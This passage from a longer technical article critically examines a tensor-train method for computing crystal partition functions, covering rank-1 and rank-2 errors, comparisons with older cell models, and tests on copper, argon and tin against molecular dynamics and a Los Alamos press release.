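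The table shows that the argument fails for small δ. When δ is a tenth of a thermal width, the determinant is only 1% of the maximum, and the condition number of S is 400. The two pivots are then so close together that the second adds almost nothing.

The argument holds for large δ, but a large determinant does not make the energy more accurate there. Once the mixed values vanish, S is a multiple of the identity matrix and the train is the sum of two identical peaks, one at each pivot, so Z is exactly twice the rank-1 result. This adds ln 2 to ln Z at every temperature and volume, which cancels in the differences that give E and P. The second pivot can change the energy or the pressure only to the extent that the integrand is not steep. In the example, the best energy comes from δ = 1.6 widths, where the determinant is 8% below its maximum, but this removes only a little over half of the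 rank-1 error.

In a three-dimensional crystal, the mixed value also depends on where the cut falls. For the copper block with linear springs between nearest neighbours only, and with δ equal to one thermal width, the first cut moves one atom along one axis relative to everything else. This raises the energy by kT/2, and the mixed value is 0.607 of the peak. The third cut moves one atom along all three axes, and the mixed value is 0.22 of the peak. The cut halfway along the train moves half the crystal past the other half. This strains about 20 times as many bonds as moving one atom, and the mixed value is around 10⁻¹⁴ of the peak.

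A second pivot at this distance therefore affects the energy only near the two ends of the train. For such a crystal, rank 2 changes the total energy by less than about kT, regardless of the number of atoms. For the 256-atom block at 300 K, that is at most 0.1 meV per atom.

Truong and colleagues also state that in cubic crystals of one element all the matrices Mᵏ are identical, and so are all the cores between the first and the last. This would reduce the calculation to four fibres of 20 points each, or 80 energy evaluations. The claim cannot be strictly true, because the mixed values range from 0.607 to 10⁻¹⁴. It becomes accurate only when all the mixed values are negligible, and then the second pivot no longer affects E or P. If a program copied the same core and matrix along the whole train anyway, it would repeat the correction at every coordinate. The change in energy would then grow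 with the number of atoms and depend on which cut supplied the matrix. Truong and colleagues do not say whether their rank-2 calculations used this shortcut.

### Choices that the paper leaves open

Truong and colleagues do not give values for the number of grid points n, the grid width, the distance δ or the two difference steps, and they do not name the quadrature rule. They say only that each grid is symmetric about its site, so the site is on a grid point if n is odd.

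The thermal width, which grows as the square root of the temperature, sets the scale for the grid. The nine-point grid in the worked example extends four widths to either side at 300 K, but only two at 1,200 K, where it cuts off the tails of the peak. This makes I 2.3% too small and the energy 22 meV per atom too low. At 75 K the points are two widths apart, and I is 1.4% too large. To reuse the same energies over a range of temperatures, a user needs a grid with points close enough together for the lowest temperature and an extent wide enough for the highest. A grid of 17 points would be enough for 300 to 1,200 K.

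The rank-2 scheme needs a wider grid than the rank-1 scheme. The fibre through the second pivot peaks at a distance δ from the centre, so a grid just wide enough for the first peak cuts off one side of the second peak.

The determinant is a poor guide for choosing δ because it keeps rising after the energy has started to get worse. Setting δ to a fixed number of thermal widths does not work either. In the two-atom example, the mixed value would then be the same at every temperature, so rank 2 would give exactly the same energy as rank 1. Even with δ fixed in ångströms, the energy depends on the value chosen, and increasing δ from one thermal width to two lowers the energy by 0.05 kT.

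## What rank 1 leaves out: atoms that move together

The rank-1 formula treats each coordinate as if the rest of the crystal were frozen. In a real crystal, an atom's neighbours shift when it moves towards them, so moving a group of atoms together can take less energy than the fibres imply. For linear springs, ignoring this joint motion makes Z too small and the free energy too high, but the internal energy is still correct, and sometimes the pressure is as well.

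### Older models with frozen neighbours

Several older models of solids make the same approximation. Truong and colleagues do not cite them, so the comparison has to start from the formulas.

In the simplest case, the energy along every fibre is quadratic, and the rank-1 approximation describes an Einstein crystal whose springs have stiffnesses Hₖₖ, the diagonal entries of the Hessian.

In 1937 John Lennard-Jones and A. F. Devonshire proposed a cell theory of dense gases and liquids in "Critical phenomena in gases – I", which Fowler reviewed for the Royal Society (*Referee's report by Ralph Howard Fowler*, 1937). In the theory, each molecule moves within its own cell while its neighbours stay at the centres of theirs. The theory also spreads the neighbours evenly over a sphere, so the energy depends only on the molecule's distance from the centre of its cell. In 1954 J. A. Barker estimated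 the effect of correlations between neighbouring cells and found it negligible for many purposes. Taylor (1956) modified the theory in *Refinement of the Lennard‐Jones and Devonshire Theory of Liquids and Dense Gases*.

The particle-in-cell model applies the same idea to a crystal, without the spherical averaging. Geophysicists have used it for iron in the Earth's core. Gannarelli, Alfè and Gillan, in *The particle-in-cell model for ab initio thermodynamics*, define φ(u) as the energy needed to displace one atom by the vector u while all the others stay on their sites. The configurational integral is then

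Z ≈ exp(−βU₀) × [∫ exp(−βφ(u)) d³u]ᴺ

*Physical Properties of Iron in the Inner Core* describes this as a mean-field approach. Rank 1 goes one step further by replacing φ(x, y, z) with φ(x, 0, 0) + φ(0, y, 0) + φ(0, 0, z), which splits the three-dimensional integral into three one-dimensional ones.

The local harmonic model, which LeSar, Najafabadi and Srolovitz introduced in 1989 for defects in solids, keeps only the quadratic part of φ. Its free energy contains the determinant of each atom's 3 × 3 block of the Hessian, whereas rank 1 has the product of the block's three diagonal entries. The two agree in a cubic crystal of one element, where the block is a multiple of the identity matrix. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the free-energy-minimization method* used three interatomic potentials for copper to test a method based on this model. The method was less accurate than thermodynamic integration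 or a calculation with all the normal modes, but all three methods gave similar free energies for perfect crystals.

Mean-field potential methods instead simplify φ by estimating it from the energy of the perfect crystal at slightly larger and smaller lattice spacings, without displacing individual atoms.

The direct integral approach of Ning, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Solution to the key problem of statistical physics*, gives the same formula as rank 1 for a cubic crystal. The formula multiplies exp(−βU₀) by the 3Nth power of an "effective length", which is the fibre integral I in the rank-1 formula. Ning and colleagues tested it on copper with a tight-binding potential six years before Truong and colleagues did.

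Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later applied the direct integral approach in *Equation of state of rhenium under high temperatures and pressures*, where they criticise the particle-in-cell model because its atoms vibrate independently. But their own formula is a product over coordinates, so it also neglects correlations between atoms, as well as those between the x, y and z motion of a single atom. Truong and colleagues add the tensor-train derivation, in which this formula is the first of a series of approximations with increasing rank.

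### The free energy of a crystal with linear springs

With linear springs, both integrals have closed forms. The exact Z contains the determinant of the Hessian, and the rank-1 result Z₁ has the product of its diagonal entries instead. This gives

Z₁/Z = √(det H / ∏ Hₖₖ)

F₁ − F = (kT/2) ln(∏ Hₖₖ / det H)

where H leaves out the rigid shifts, for example because one atom is fixed. Hadamard's inequality says that the determinant of such a matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries. Z₁ is therefore never larger than Z, and F₁ is never lower than F.

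A chain of N atoms between two walls shows why. Neighbouring atoms are joined by springs of stiffness k, and so are the end atoms and the walls. If its neighbours are frozen, each atom pulls against two springs, so every Hₖₖ is 2k. Now integrate over the atoms one at a time, from the left:

1. The first atom has stiffness 2k, as in rank 1.
2. The second atom is now connected to the wall by two springs in series, which have a combined stiffness of k/2. The spring to the third atom, which is still fixed, adds k, so the total is 3k/2.
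3. The third atom has three springs in series on its left, so its stiffness is k/3 + k = 4k/3.

The stiffness keeps falling towards k. The determinant is the product of all these values, kᴺ × 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × …, which equals (N + 1)kᴺ. Rank 1 uses (2k)ᴺ instead. The same argument proves Hadamard's inequality in general, because integrating over one coordinate never makes the others stiffer.

| Atoms in the chain | Exact determinant (units of kᴺ) | Rank-1 product (units of kᴺ) | Z₁/Z | Excess free energy per atom |
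| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.07 kT |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.12 kT |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.23 kT |
| 100 | 101 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.32 kT |

The two-atom chain is the earlier pair with coupling c = 0.5. The rank-1 approximation built from the fibres through the peak makes its Z 13% too small. The first term of the singular value decomposition also has rank 1, but it makes Z only 3.7% too small. Its factors are wider than those fibres, but its value at the peak is slightly wrong.

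The Einstein crystal that Frenkel and Ladd's method starts from errs in the opposite direction. Its springs reproduce the displacements of atoms whose neighbours also move, so for this pair they have only 75% of the stiffness Hₖₖ. Its free energy for the pair is therefore 0.14 kT too low, and the rank-1 value is too high by the same amount.

For a very long chain, the excess approaches (kT/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.35 kT per atom, or about 9 meV at 300 K. In a cubic crystal of one element, all the diagonal entries are equal, so each is the arithmetic mean of the normal-mode stiffnesses. The determinant depends on their geometric mean instead, and the excess per atom is

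(F₁ − F)/N = (3kT/2) ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

For a face-centred cubic crystal with equal springs between nearest neighbours, the arithmetic mean is 4k and the geometric mean is about 3.4k. The rank-1 free energy is therefore about 0.25 kT per atom too high, or 6 meV at 300 K.

### Why the energy can still be right

At a fixed volume, the ratio of ∏ Hₖₖ to det H does not depend on temperature, so ln Z₁ and ln Z differ by a constant. Differentiating with respect to β to get the energy removes this constant. This is an example of the equipartition theorem, by which a coordinate with a quadratic energy has a mean potential energy of kT/2, however stiff its spring is. The error is entirely in the entropy, which is 0.35k per atom too low for the long chain.

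Rigid shifts are an exception, because a rank-1 calculation includes them as three extra vibrations. They add 3kT/2 to the energy of the whole crystal, or only 0.15 meV per atom for 256 atoms at 300 K.

Equipartition also explains Ning and colleagues' result for C₆₀, a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. They calculated its internal energy five times, using the fibres of a different atom each time. The atoms are equivalent, but the x, y and z axes point in different directions relative to each atom's bonds, so the fibres differed. The internal energies were the same, which Ning and colleagues took as support for their claim that the choice of axes does not matter.

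The energies would agree even if the free energies did not. Suppose an atom has stiffnesses of 1 and 4 along two perpendicular directions. The product of the stiffness matrix's diagonal entries is 4 when the axes lie along these directions, but rotating the axes by 45° makes both entries 2.5 and their product 6.25. The rotation raises the rank-1 free energy by 0.22 kT and leaves the energy unchanged.

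Their copper results show that an energy comparison can be a weak test. For 4,000 atoms at fixed volume, heating from 300 to 800 K raises the energy by 127.9 meV per atom in the direct integral approach and by 128.0 meV in molecular dynamics. Equipartition alone predicts 129.3 meV, so the comparison tests only the 1.3 meV difference, which comes from anharmonic motion and which the formula reproduces well.

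### When the pressure is right

The pressure depends on how the missing factor changes with volume:

P₁ − P = −(kT/2) d/dV ln(∏ Hₖₖ / det H)

The error is zero if expanding the crystal softens all the springs by the same proportion. In the chain of equal springs, for example, the ratio of 2ᴺ to N + 1 does not depend on k, so the pressure is exact.

Gannarelli and colleagues found almost this behaviour in iron at the pressures of the Earth's core. The particle-in-cell model gave the wrong geometric-mean frequency, but the error in the logarithm of that frequency was nearly the same at every volume. At 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 K, the model's thermal pressure (the increase in pressure when the crystal is heated at constant volume) agreed closely with a calculation using the full set of normal modes. They attribute this to iron's vibration frequencies all scaling by nearly the same factor when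 the volume changes.

Expansion can soften different kinds of springs by different amounts. For the pair with c = 0.5, if a 1% expansion softens the springs to the lattice sites by 4% and the spring between the atoms by 6%, the vibrational part of the rank-1 pressure is 7% too high. Swapping the two percentages makes it 6% too low.

Alexandrov and Petsev prove a related result for nickel–aluminium. They divide the crystal into its nickel and aluminium sublattices and compare the exact harmonic integral with the product of separate integrals for each sublattice. Leaving out the coupling between the sublattices does not change the harmonic energy, but at 100 K it raises the free energy by 2.88 meV per atom, or 0.33 kT, and lowers the pressure by 0.095 GPa, about 14% of the simulated value. The coupling is strong because all eight nearest neighbours of each atom belong to the other sublattice.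 Rank 1 in atomic coordinates also omits the coupling within each sublattice, but its measured pressure error for this alloy is smaller, at 6 to 7%.

### Which comparisons test the method

Agreement on the pressure is therefore stronger evidence for rank 1 than agreement on the energy, especially in a crystal with several kinds of bonds. In a simple metal, however, the error in the pressure may largely cancel. The strongest test is to compare the absolute free energy or entropy, because it contains the whole missing factor. Frenkel–Ladd switching can provide a reference value.

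A phase boundary is an intermediate test because it depends on the difference between two free energies. If the rank-1 approximation overestimates both by the same amount, the boundary does not move. In tin, the two errors may differ because the two phases have different arrangements of neighbours and so different spreads of mode stiffness.

In *Comparison of two efficient methods for calculating partition functions*, Gong, Ning and colleagues (2019) compared the direct integral approach with nested sampling on argon, using a Lennard-Jones potential. Nested sampling is a Monte Carlo method that estimates Z by restricting random arrangements to lower and lower energies. The direct integral's pressures differed from those of molecular dynamics by an average of 0.2 to 2.5% at the four densities tested. Nested sampling had errors of 4.5 to 10% at the three lower densities and failed at the highest,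 even though it needed about 270,000 times as many energy evaluations. Both methods compute Z, but Gong and colleagues compared only energies and pressures, so the test does not show which method gives the better free energy.

Percentage errors in the energy can also be misleading. The direct integral's largest average error for argon was 5.5%, at a density of 2.43 g/cm³. At this density, the crystal's static energy is about −37 meV per atom, and the thermal energy cancels it at around 140 K. The total energy is close to zero near that temperature, so even a tiny error is a large percentage of it.

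### What rank 1 keeps and how to recover the rest

At rank 1, each fibre contains the exact energy along its axis, including the steep rise when an atom comes close to a neighbour. A harmonic calculation leaves out this rise because it assumes linear springs.

The anharmonic motion of an atom among frozen neighbours can be quite different from its motion in a real crystal. For iron at 6,000 K and 7 Å³ per atom, Gannarelli and colleagues found that anharmonic motion raised the free energy by about 15 meV per atom in the particle-in-cell calculation but lowered it in the full calculation. The particle-in-cell effect therefore has the wrong sign, although it is small compared with kT, which is 517 meV at this temperature.

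The cubic terms in the energy are one likely reason. In a face-centred or body-centred cubic crystal of one element, moving an atom the same distance in opposite directions changes the energy by the same amount, so the fibres contain no cubic terms. All the cubic terms involve several atoms, and rank 1 omits them. In the expansion that Alexandrov and Petsev use, these terms never raise the free energy at leading order. Rank 1 keeps the quartic terms along each axis, which usually raise the free energy. When the springs are nonlinear, Hadamard's inequality no longer guarantees that F₁ is too high.

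Rank 1 also loses some of the anharmonicity that the particle-in-cell model includes. Gannarelli and colleagues fitted φ for iron with a fourth-order polynomial. At leading order in temperature, the rank-1 approximation of this polynomial keeps three quarters of the quartic contribution from motion within the hexagonal layers and five eighths of the cubic contribution. It loses the whole contribution from the term that couples motion within the layers to motion perpendicular to them.

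Normal-mode coordinates remove the harmonic part of the error, but each distinct mode then needs its own fibre. The anharmonic terms still couple the modes, and for nickel–aluminium the rank-1 pressure is less accurate in these coordinates than in atomic ones.

A correction to the rank-1 Z can recover the harmonic coupling with less computation. Gannarelli and colleagues point out that a program that displaces one atom usually computes the forces on all the others too, but the particle-in-cell model does not use these forces. In a cubic crystal of one element, the forces from a few small displacements of one atom give the whole Hessian. Multiplying the rank-1 Z by √(∏ Hₖₖ / det H) would then make the result exact for linear springs and keep the anharmonic motion along each axis.

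Higher ranks can also restore the coupling if the pivots are well chosen. For the pair with c = 0.5, adding a second pivot with both atoms displaced by two thermal widths raises Z from 87% to 92% of the exact value. With three pivots, at the centre and one thermal width to either side, Z reaches 98.6%. In a crystal, the pivots must capture the important joint motions at every link of the train, and the rigid shifts on the superdiagonal do not.

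## Tests on copper, argon and tin

Truong and colleagues tested the rank-1 and rank-2 schemes on copper, argon and tin. In each test, the tensor train and the simulation used the same interatomic potential, so the comparison checks the integration over atomic positions and the finite differences that follow it. It does not test whether the potential describes the real elements, because an error in the potential affects both results equally.

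The tests on copper and argon compare the internal energy and the pressure at fixed density. The test on tin compares the free energies of two crystal structures, so it is the only one that depends on ln Z itself and not just on its derivatives.

The copper and argon crystals are face-centred cubic, and each density fixes the distance between atoms:

| Element | Density (g/cm³) | Edge of the cubic cell (Å) | Nearest-neighbour distance (Å) |
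| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copper | 8.94 | 3.614 | 2.556 |
| Copper | 9.21 | 3.579 | 2.530 |
| Copper | 9.49 | 3.543 | 2.505 |
| Argon | 3.23 | 4.347 | 3.074 |
| Argon | 3.35 | 4.295 | 3.037 |
| Argon | 3.48 | 4.240 | 2.998 |

The lowest copper density is close to that of the metal at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. The argon is far more compressed. Solid argon has a density of about 1.8 g/cm³ at low pressure and reaches the densities in the table only above 10 GPa.

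### Copper

The copper potential is the second-moment approximation to tight binding. Each atom's energy is a sum of repulsions from its neighbours minus a bonding term, which is the square root of a second sum over the neighbours. Because of the square root, each extra neighbour strengthens the bonding by less than the one before.

The reference simulations are the 4-picosecond runs of 256 atoms described earlier. Truong and colleagues plot the results and call the agreement excellent for both energy and pressure at ranks 1 and 2, but they give no numerical errors. The second pivot made no visible difference, which is consistent with the earlier estimate that it shifts the energy of a crystal of this kind by at most 0.1 meV per atom at 300 K.

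Agreement on the energy is weak evidence, since equipartition fixes most of the thermal energy however the atoms are coupled. Agreement on the pressure is stronger evidence, but part of the pressure doesn't depend on the configurational integral. At 9.49 g/cm³ and room temperature, real copper is under a pressure of roughly 10 GPa, of which only about 2 GPa is thermal. The rest is the static pressure, −dU₀/dV, which can be computed from the energy of the perfect lattice at two volumes. If the rank-1 scheme got the thermal part wrong by 5%, the total would be off by 0.1 GPa, or 1%. At 8.94 g/cm³ the static and thermal parts nearly cancel at room temperature, so the same error would be a much larger percentage of the total.

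The simulations also have errors. If the atoms take about 0.2 picoseconds to reach an arrangement independent of the last, a 4-picosecond run contains about 20 independent samples. For 256 atoms at 300 K, that implies a standard error of about 0.4 meV per atom in the energy and about 0.02 GPa in the pressure, or 1% of the thermal pressure. Truong and colleagues list no separate equilibration period, and discarding the start of the run would leave even fewer samples. The copper test can therefore rule out errors of several per cent in the thermal pressure, but not much smaller ones.

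### A neural network for argon

For argon, the potential is a Hierarchically Interacting Particle Neural Network (HIP-NN), a design that *Hierarchical modeling of molecular energies using a deep neural network* (2017) introduced for molecules. The network's description of an arrangement of atoms does not change if the whole system moves or rotates, or if identical atoms swap places. Each atom has a list of numerical features, which interaction layers mix with those of other atoms within a certain radius. The total energy is the sum of contributions from successive stages of this process.

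The argon network has 60 features per atom, two interaction layers and a cutoff of 5.5 Å. At the test densities, each atom has 42 others within this distance. The two layers together extend the range to 11 Å, so the energy assigned to one atom can depend on several hundred others. The simulated block is only about 17 Å wide, so the energy of an atom in the middle can depend on both a displaced atom and that atom's periodic copy. A simulation in the same block has the same artefact, so the artefact should not affect the comparison.

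The training data came from MP2, a quantum-chemical method that includes the correlated motion of electrons to second order. Argon atoms attract each other only through such correlations, and a simpler calculation that leaves them out would give no attraction at all. MP2 is expensive, so Truong and colleagues used active learning to decide which arrangements were worth computing:

1. Train eight networks on the data collected so far.
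2. Run molecular dynamics on a cluster of up to 40 atoms. A weak inward force of 0.01 eV/Å, outside a radius of 7 Å, keeps the cluster together.
3. Stop when the networks disagree, that is, when the standard deviation of their force predictions exceeds 0.25 eV/Å.
4. Compute such arrangements with MP2, add them to the data and train again.

After 20 rounds they had 425 MP2 calculations. They used 80% of these to train the final network, 10% to validate it and 10% to test it.

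Clusters like these may be a poor guide to a highly compressed crystal. Forty atoms spread evenly through a sphere of radius 7 Å have a density of 1.8 g/cm³, little more than half the lowest density in the argon test. Atoms in a hot cluster sometimes come much closer together than average, so the data may include some distances of around 3 Å. But in the crystal every atom has twelve neighbours at that distance at once, so the network is probably extrapolating. The test set of about 42 structures came from the same clusters and would not reveal a problem. This matters for predicting the pressure of real argon, but it does not invalidate the integration test, which can use any smooth potential. Truong and colleagues say they built the model mainly to show that some potentials need a higher rank.

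### Why did argon need a second pivot?

At rank 1, the argon results were further from molecular dynamics than the copper results were. Rank 2 brought both energy and pressure closer at all three densities. Truong and colleagues attribute the need for rank 2 to the potential, which they call non-pairwise because its energy is not a sum over pairs of atoms.

This explanation is doubtful, because rank 1 was enough for copper and tin, whose potentials are not pairwise either. The square root in the copper formula makes the strength of each bond depend on the atom's other neighbours, and the tin potential also depends on the angles between bonds. A pairwise energy also does not guarantee a low rank, since two atoms joined by a single spring already have a Boltzmann factor of rank higher than 1.

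The compression could be the cause instead. Argon atoms 3 Å apart repel each other steeply, and the stiffness of the crystal changes quickly with distance. Gong and colleagues used the equivalent of rank 1 for argon with the pairwise Lennard-Jones potential and got average pressure errors of 0.2 to 2.5%. That fits the explanation of Truong and colleagues but does not confirm it, because the potential and the densities were both different. Truong and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would run a pairwise potential and the neural network at the same densities, with both ranks and a longer simulation.

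The size of the improvement is also puzzling. The estimate applied to copper above, which assumes linear springs between nearest neighbours, implies that a second pivot changes the energy by at most 0.1 meV per atom at 300 K. The pressure changes by a few megapascals, out of a total of more than 10 GPa. Neither change would be visible on a plot. If nearest neighbours dominate in compressed argon too, a correctly computed second pivot should have made almost no difference.

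One possible explanation is that the method takes a shortcut by copying one core and one pivot matrix along the whole train, which makes the correction grow with the number of atoms and depend on δ, the distance between the pivots. If Truong and colleagues chose δ after seeing the molecular dynamics results, the better agreement would be partly due to fitting. Another possible explanation is strong anharmonic coupling in the network's energy. The published details are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so the argon result is weaker evidence for the rank-2 scheme than it first appears.

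### The two forms of tin

Tin has two common crystal structures: α-tin, a brittle semiconductor with the diamond structure, and β-tin, a white metal with a tetragonal structure. When cooled, β-tin slowly turns into α-tin and expands by about 26%, which makes the metal crumble, a process called tin pest. Deffrennes, Faure and colleagues (2022) reviewed the measurements in *Tin (Sn) at high pressure* and adopted 285 ± 2 K as the temperature at which the two forms are in equilibrium at atmospheric pressure. Some quick measurements gave values above 300 K because the samples did not have time to reach equilibrium.

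At each pressure, the transition temperature is where the Gibbs free energies of the two forms cross. The crossings at different pressures form the phase boundary.

To find the reference boundary, Truong and colleagues ran Calphy's temperature sweep for both structures at 41 pressures, from 0 to 2 GPa in steps of 0.05 GPa, for a total of 82 sweeps. Each sweep covered 100 to 600 K in 50,000 steps of one femtosecond, after 10,000 steps of equilibration. The temperature therefore changed by 10 K per picosecond, compared with 3 K per picosecond in the titanium and zirconium calculations described earlier. The faster change turns more work into heat, which the forward and backward sweeps have to cancel.

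The tensor-train calculation used rank 1. For each structure and temperature, it computed Z and the pressure P, and then

G = (−kT ln Z + PV)/N

This leaves out the kinetic part of the free energy, which is the same for both structures at a given temperature and so does not affect the crossing. Truong and colleagues fitted the Calphy crossings to a grid with 25 K spacing to compare the two boundaries, and report close agreement.

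Truong and colleagues used the tensor train instead of simulation to calculate the free energy, but they still ran molecular dynamics to prepare the starting structures at each pressure.

### How steep the boundary is

The tin potential comes from *Atomistic Simulations of Pure Tin Based on a New Modified Embedded-Atom Method* (2018), by Ko, Kim and colleagues. In a modified embedded-atom (MEAM) potential, an atom's energy depends on the electron density that its neighbours supply, which depends partly on the angles at which they sit. Ko and colleagues fitted 14 parameters to the energies and forces of 63 atomic arrangements, which they computed with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for solids.

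Their results allow a rough estimate of the boundary. At absolute zero, the α form is lower in energy by 33 meV per atom. As the temperature rises, the higher entropy of the β form makes up the difference. In the quasiharmonic approximation, which treats the springs as linear but lets their stiffness change with volume, Ko and colleagues found a crossing at 460 ± 5 K at zero pressure. The average entropy difference up to that temperature is therefore about

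33 meV / 460 K = 0.072 meV/K = 0.83k per atom

Real tin has a similar value. Deffrennes and colleagues quote a transition enthalpy of 2.101 kJ/mol, which gives 0.89k per atom when divided by 285 K. However, they note that the only two measurements of this enthalpy conflict.

Pressure favours the β form because it is denser. The lattice constants in the tin potential give 35.6 Å³ per atom for α and 27.5 Å³ for β, a difference of 8.1 Å³. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives the slope of the boundary as the volume difference divided by the entropy difference, which is about −700 K per GPa here. The boundary falls from 460 K at zero pressure to 100 K at about 0.5 GPa. Above roughly 0.65 GPa, the β form is stable at every temperature.

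If this estimate is right, the free energies cross between 100 and 600 K at only about 11 of the 41 pressures. The other 30 or so pairs of sweeps would show only that β-tin has the lower free energy throughout that range.

Ko and colleagues found that β-tin melts at 368 K in their potential, compared with 505 K in reality. At zero pressure, the α–β crossing at 460 K would then lie above the melting point of the β form, and both methods would be comparing crystals at a temperature where at least one should be liquid. The comparison is still possible because a superheated crystal can survive a short simulation and the integral over a single well does not include the liquid, but that part of the line would not be a boundary between stable phases.

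### From free-energy error to temperature error

An error in the free-energy difference between the two structures moves the crossing. Near the crossing, the difference changes with temperature at a rate equal to the entropy difference ΔS, so

temperature error = error in ΔG / ΔS

The rank-1 scheme overestimates the free energy of a crystal with linear springs, by about 0.25 kT per atom in the face-centred cubic example. The resulting error in the phase boundary depends only on the difference between the errors for the two phases. If they differ by 0.05 kT per atom, the boundary at 300 K shifts by 0.05 × 300/0.9, or about 17 K, for an entropy difference of 0.9k. For the potential of Ko and colleagues, with an entropy difference of 0.83k, the shift is 18 K.

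The same error can also be expressed as a shift in pressure at fixed temperature, by dividing it by the volume difference:

| Temperature of the crossing (K) | Estimated pressure (GPa) | Shift in temperature (K) | Shift in pressure (GPa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 460 | 0 | 28 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 18 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 6 | 0.01 |

The error of a harmonic crystal is proportional to temperature, so the most demanding part of the test is the low-pressure end of the boundary, where the temperature is highest. Every shift in the table is smaller than the 0.05 GPa spacing between neighbouring Calphy runs. On a phase diagram, a reader could easily mistake an uncancelled error of 0.05 kT for close agreement, but an uncancelled error of 0.25 kT would be noticeable because it would move the boundary by about 90 K, or 0.13 GPa, at 300 K.

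The agreement for tin therefore shows that most of the rank-1 error cancels between a covalent and a metallic structure. This was far from obvious in advance, because the structures have different neighbours and different ranges of mode stiffness. The agreement does not show that either free energy is accurate on its own. Truong and colleagues could have checked this, since Calphy computes the absolute free energy of each structure, but they compare only the phase boundary.

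Small errors in the computed pressure P have little effect if the program plots G against that same pressure. If F is correct but P is too high by a small amount δP, G is too high by VδP, which is how much G would rise if the pressure really increased by δP. The point therefore moves along the correct curve. If the program instead assigns G to the intended pressure, the error remains. With δP = 0.01 GPa in both structures, the difference in G is off by 0.5 meV per atom and the crossing by 7 K. Truong and colleagues do not specify which pressure they used.

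### The potential and real tin

Truong and colleagues write that the potential is "known to accurately model" the transition temperature, but Ko and colleagues found close agreement only with DFT. They calculated 460 K with the potential and 470 K with DFT, both far above the measured value. They suggest that the quasiharmonic approximation is responsible for the overestimate.

Some of the error may also come from DFT. *First principles evaluation of phase stability in the In-Sn binary system* (2024) reports a DFT energy difference of 40 meV per atom between the two structures, about twice the experimental value, and a transition at 490 K. A potential fitted to DFT reproduces most of this error. If the energy difference were 20 meV and the entropy difference stayed at 0.83k, the calculated transition temperature would fall to about 280 K without changing how the vibrations are treated.

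Yet anharmonic motion can matter just as much. *Accurate Prediction of the α → β Phase Transformation Temperature in Tin* (2026) used a different machine-learned potential, based on the atomic cluster expansion. With this potential, the quasiharmonic approximation gave a transition temperature of 377 K, while thermodynamic integration, which includes all the anharmonic motion, gave 288 K. The β form is much more anharmonic than the α form, which lowers its free energy. With an entropy difference of 0.9k, the 89 K shift corresponds to a free-energy difference of roughly 7 meV per atom.

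That result shows how much a phase boundary in tin can depend on the anharmonic terms. The rank-1 scheme includes these terms only along single coordinates, so it leaves out, for example, the cubic term that couples the x, y and z motion of an atom in the diamond structure. Its success with the potential of Ko and colleagues may not carry over to a potential in which the β form is more anharmonic. A good test would be the 2026 potential, for which both reference temperatures are known.

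### Five core hours against 2,560

Truong and colleagues give computing times only for tin. The tensor-train method took about 5 core hours and the molecular dynamics simulations took 2,560, a ratio of 512. A core hour is one hour of work by one processor core, so 2,560 core hours take 20 hours on 128 cores. The simulations averaged about 31 core hours for each of the 82 sweeps.

The saving comes mostly from needing fewer energy evaluations. The 82 Calphy runs take 4.9 million steps even if each is counted as a single sweep plus equilibration, and the switching from the Einstein crystal adds more. The rank-1 scheme needs one fibre for α-tin and two for β-tin, each at two volumes. With 20 points per fibre, and new fibres for every temperature and pressure on a 25 K by 0.05 GPa grid, it needs about 100,000 energy evaluations. The program could need fewer if it reused fibres at different temperatures.

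The ratio of 512 is specific to this pair of calculations. It is unclear whether the 5 core hours include the molecular dynamics used to prepare the structures. Finding only the boundary would not require 82 full sweeps. Calphy can also start from one known crossing and follow the boundary directly, which avoids pressures with no crossing.

Comparing rank 1 with a quasiharmonic calculation would be more informative than comparing it with molecular dynamics, but Truong and colleagues do not do this. A quasiharmonic calculation needs only the forces from a few small displacements at each volume, so it takes about as much computation as rank 1. It includes the full harmonic coupling between atoms, which rank 1 does not, but leaves out the anharmonic motion that rank 1 partly keeps. For a crystal of identical atoms, where both methods need little computation, a user cannot choose between them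 based on the comparison with molecular dynamics.

The ratio of 512 is separate from the factor of 420 to 500 that Alexandrov and Petsev report for alloys. The alloy factor applies to their 2026 method and to reference simulations with 65,536 atoms.

### What the press release claims

According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory press release, THOR computes the configurational integral "in seconds rather than thousands of hours" and reproduces the laboratory's best simulations "more than 400 times faster". These two statements cannot describe the same calculation, because cutting 2,560 hours to ten seconds would be a speedup of nearly a million times.

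The factor of more than 400 fits the tin phase diagram, where the ratio is 512, and so do the "thousands of hours", if they are core hours. The "seconds" must refer to a smaller calculation, because 5 core hours are 18,000 core-seconds. A grid from 100 to 600 K in steps of 25 K, with 41 pressures and two structures, has 1,722 points, so each point would take about ten core-seconds. "Seconds" is therefore plausible for one free energy at one temperature and pressure, or for a single copper or argon result. Truong and colleagues are less careful in the abstract of the journal version, where they apply "within seconds of computation time" to all the results, including the tin phase diagram.

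The press release adds that the speed comes "without loss of accuracy". This is fair for copper's plotted energies and pressures, within the noise of a 4-picosecond simulation. For tin, it holds for the position of the boundary, and for argon, it requires rank 2. Truong and colleagues did not compare absolute free energies or entropies, where the rank-1 error should be largest, for any of the three materials. The phrase "the best Los Alamos simulations" also overstates the quality of the reference calculations, which were short runs of a small block with LAMMPS and routine sweeps with Calphy.

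In the University of New Mexico's version of the Los Alamos National Laboratory release, Petsev says that tensor networks offer a new standard for benchmarking other approaches. The 2025 tests instead used molecular dynamics as the benchmark for the tensor train. A tensor train could serve as the benchmark only if its own error were known, and there is no useful error bound at rank 1 or 2 with fixed pivots.

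### How much of it is AI

The press release uses the name "THOR AI", while the paper presents the method as tensor-train decomposition and interpolation. The integration involves no training, and the rank-1 and rank-2 schemes do not adapt as they run, because their pivots are fixed in advance. Adaptive TT-cross is arguably a form of learning, since it uses the entries already evaluated to choose the next ones, and some of its developers call it learning.

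Apart from the argon network, the potentials in the tests are explicit formulas with fitted parameters. Ko and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to fit the tin formula's 14 parameters to DFT data. Materials scientists routinely fit formulas with that many parameters, and did so before the current use of neural networks.

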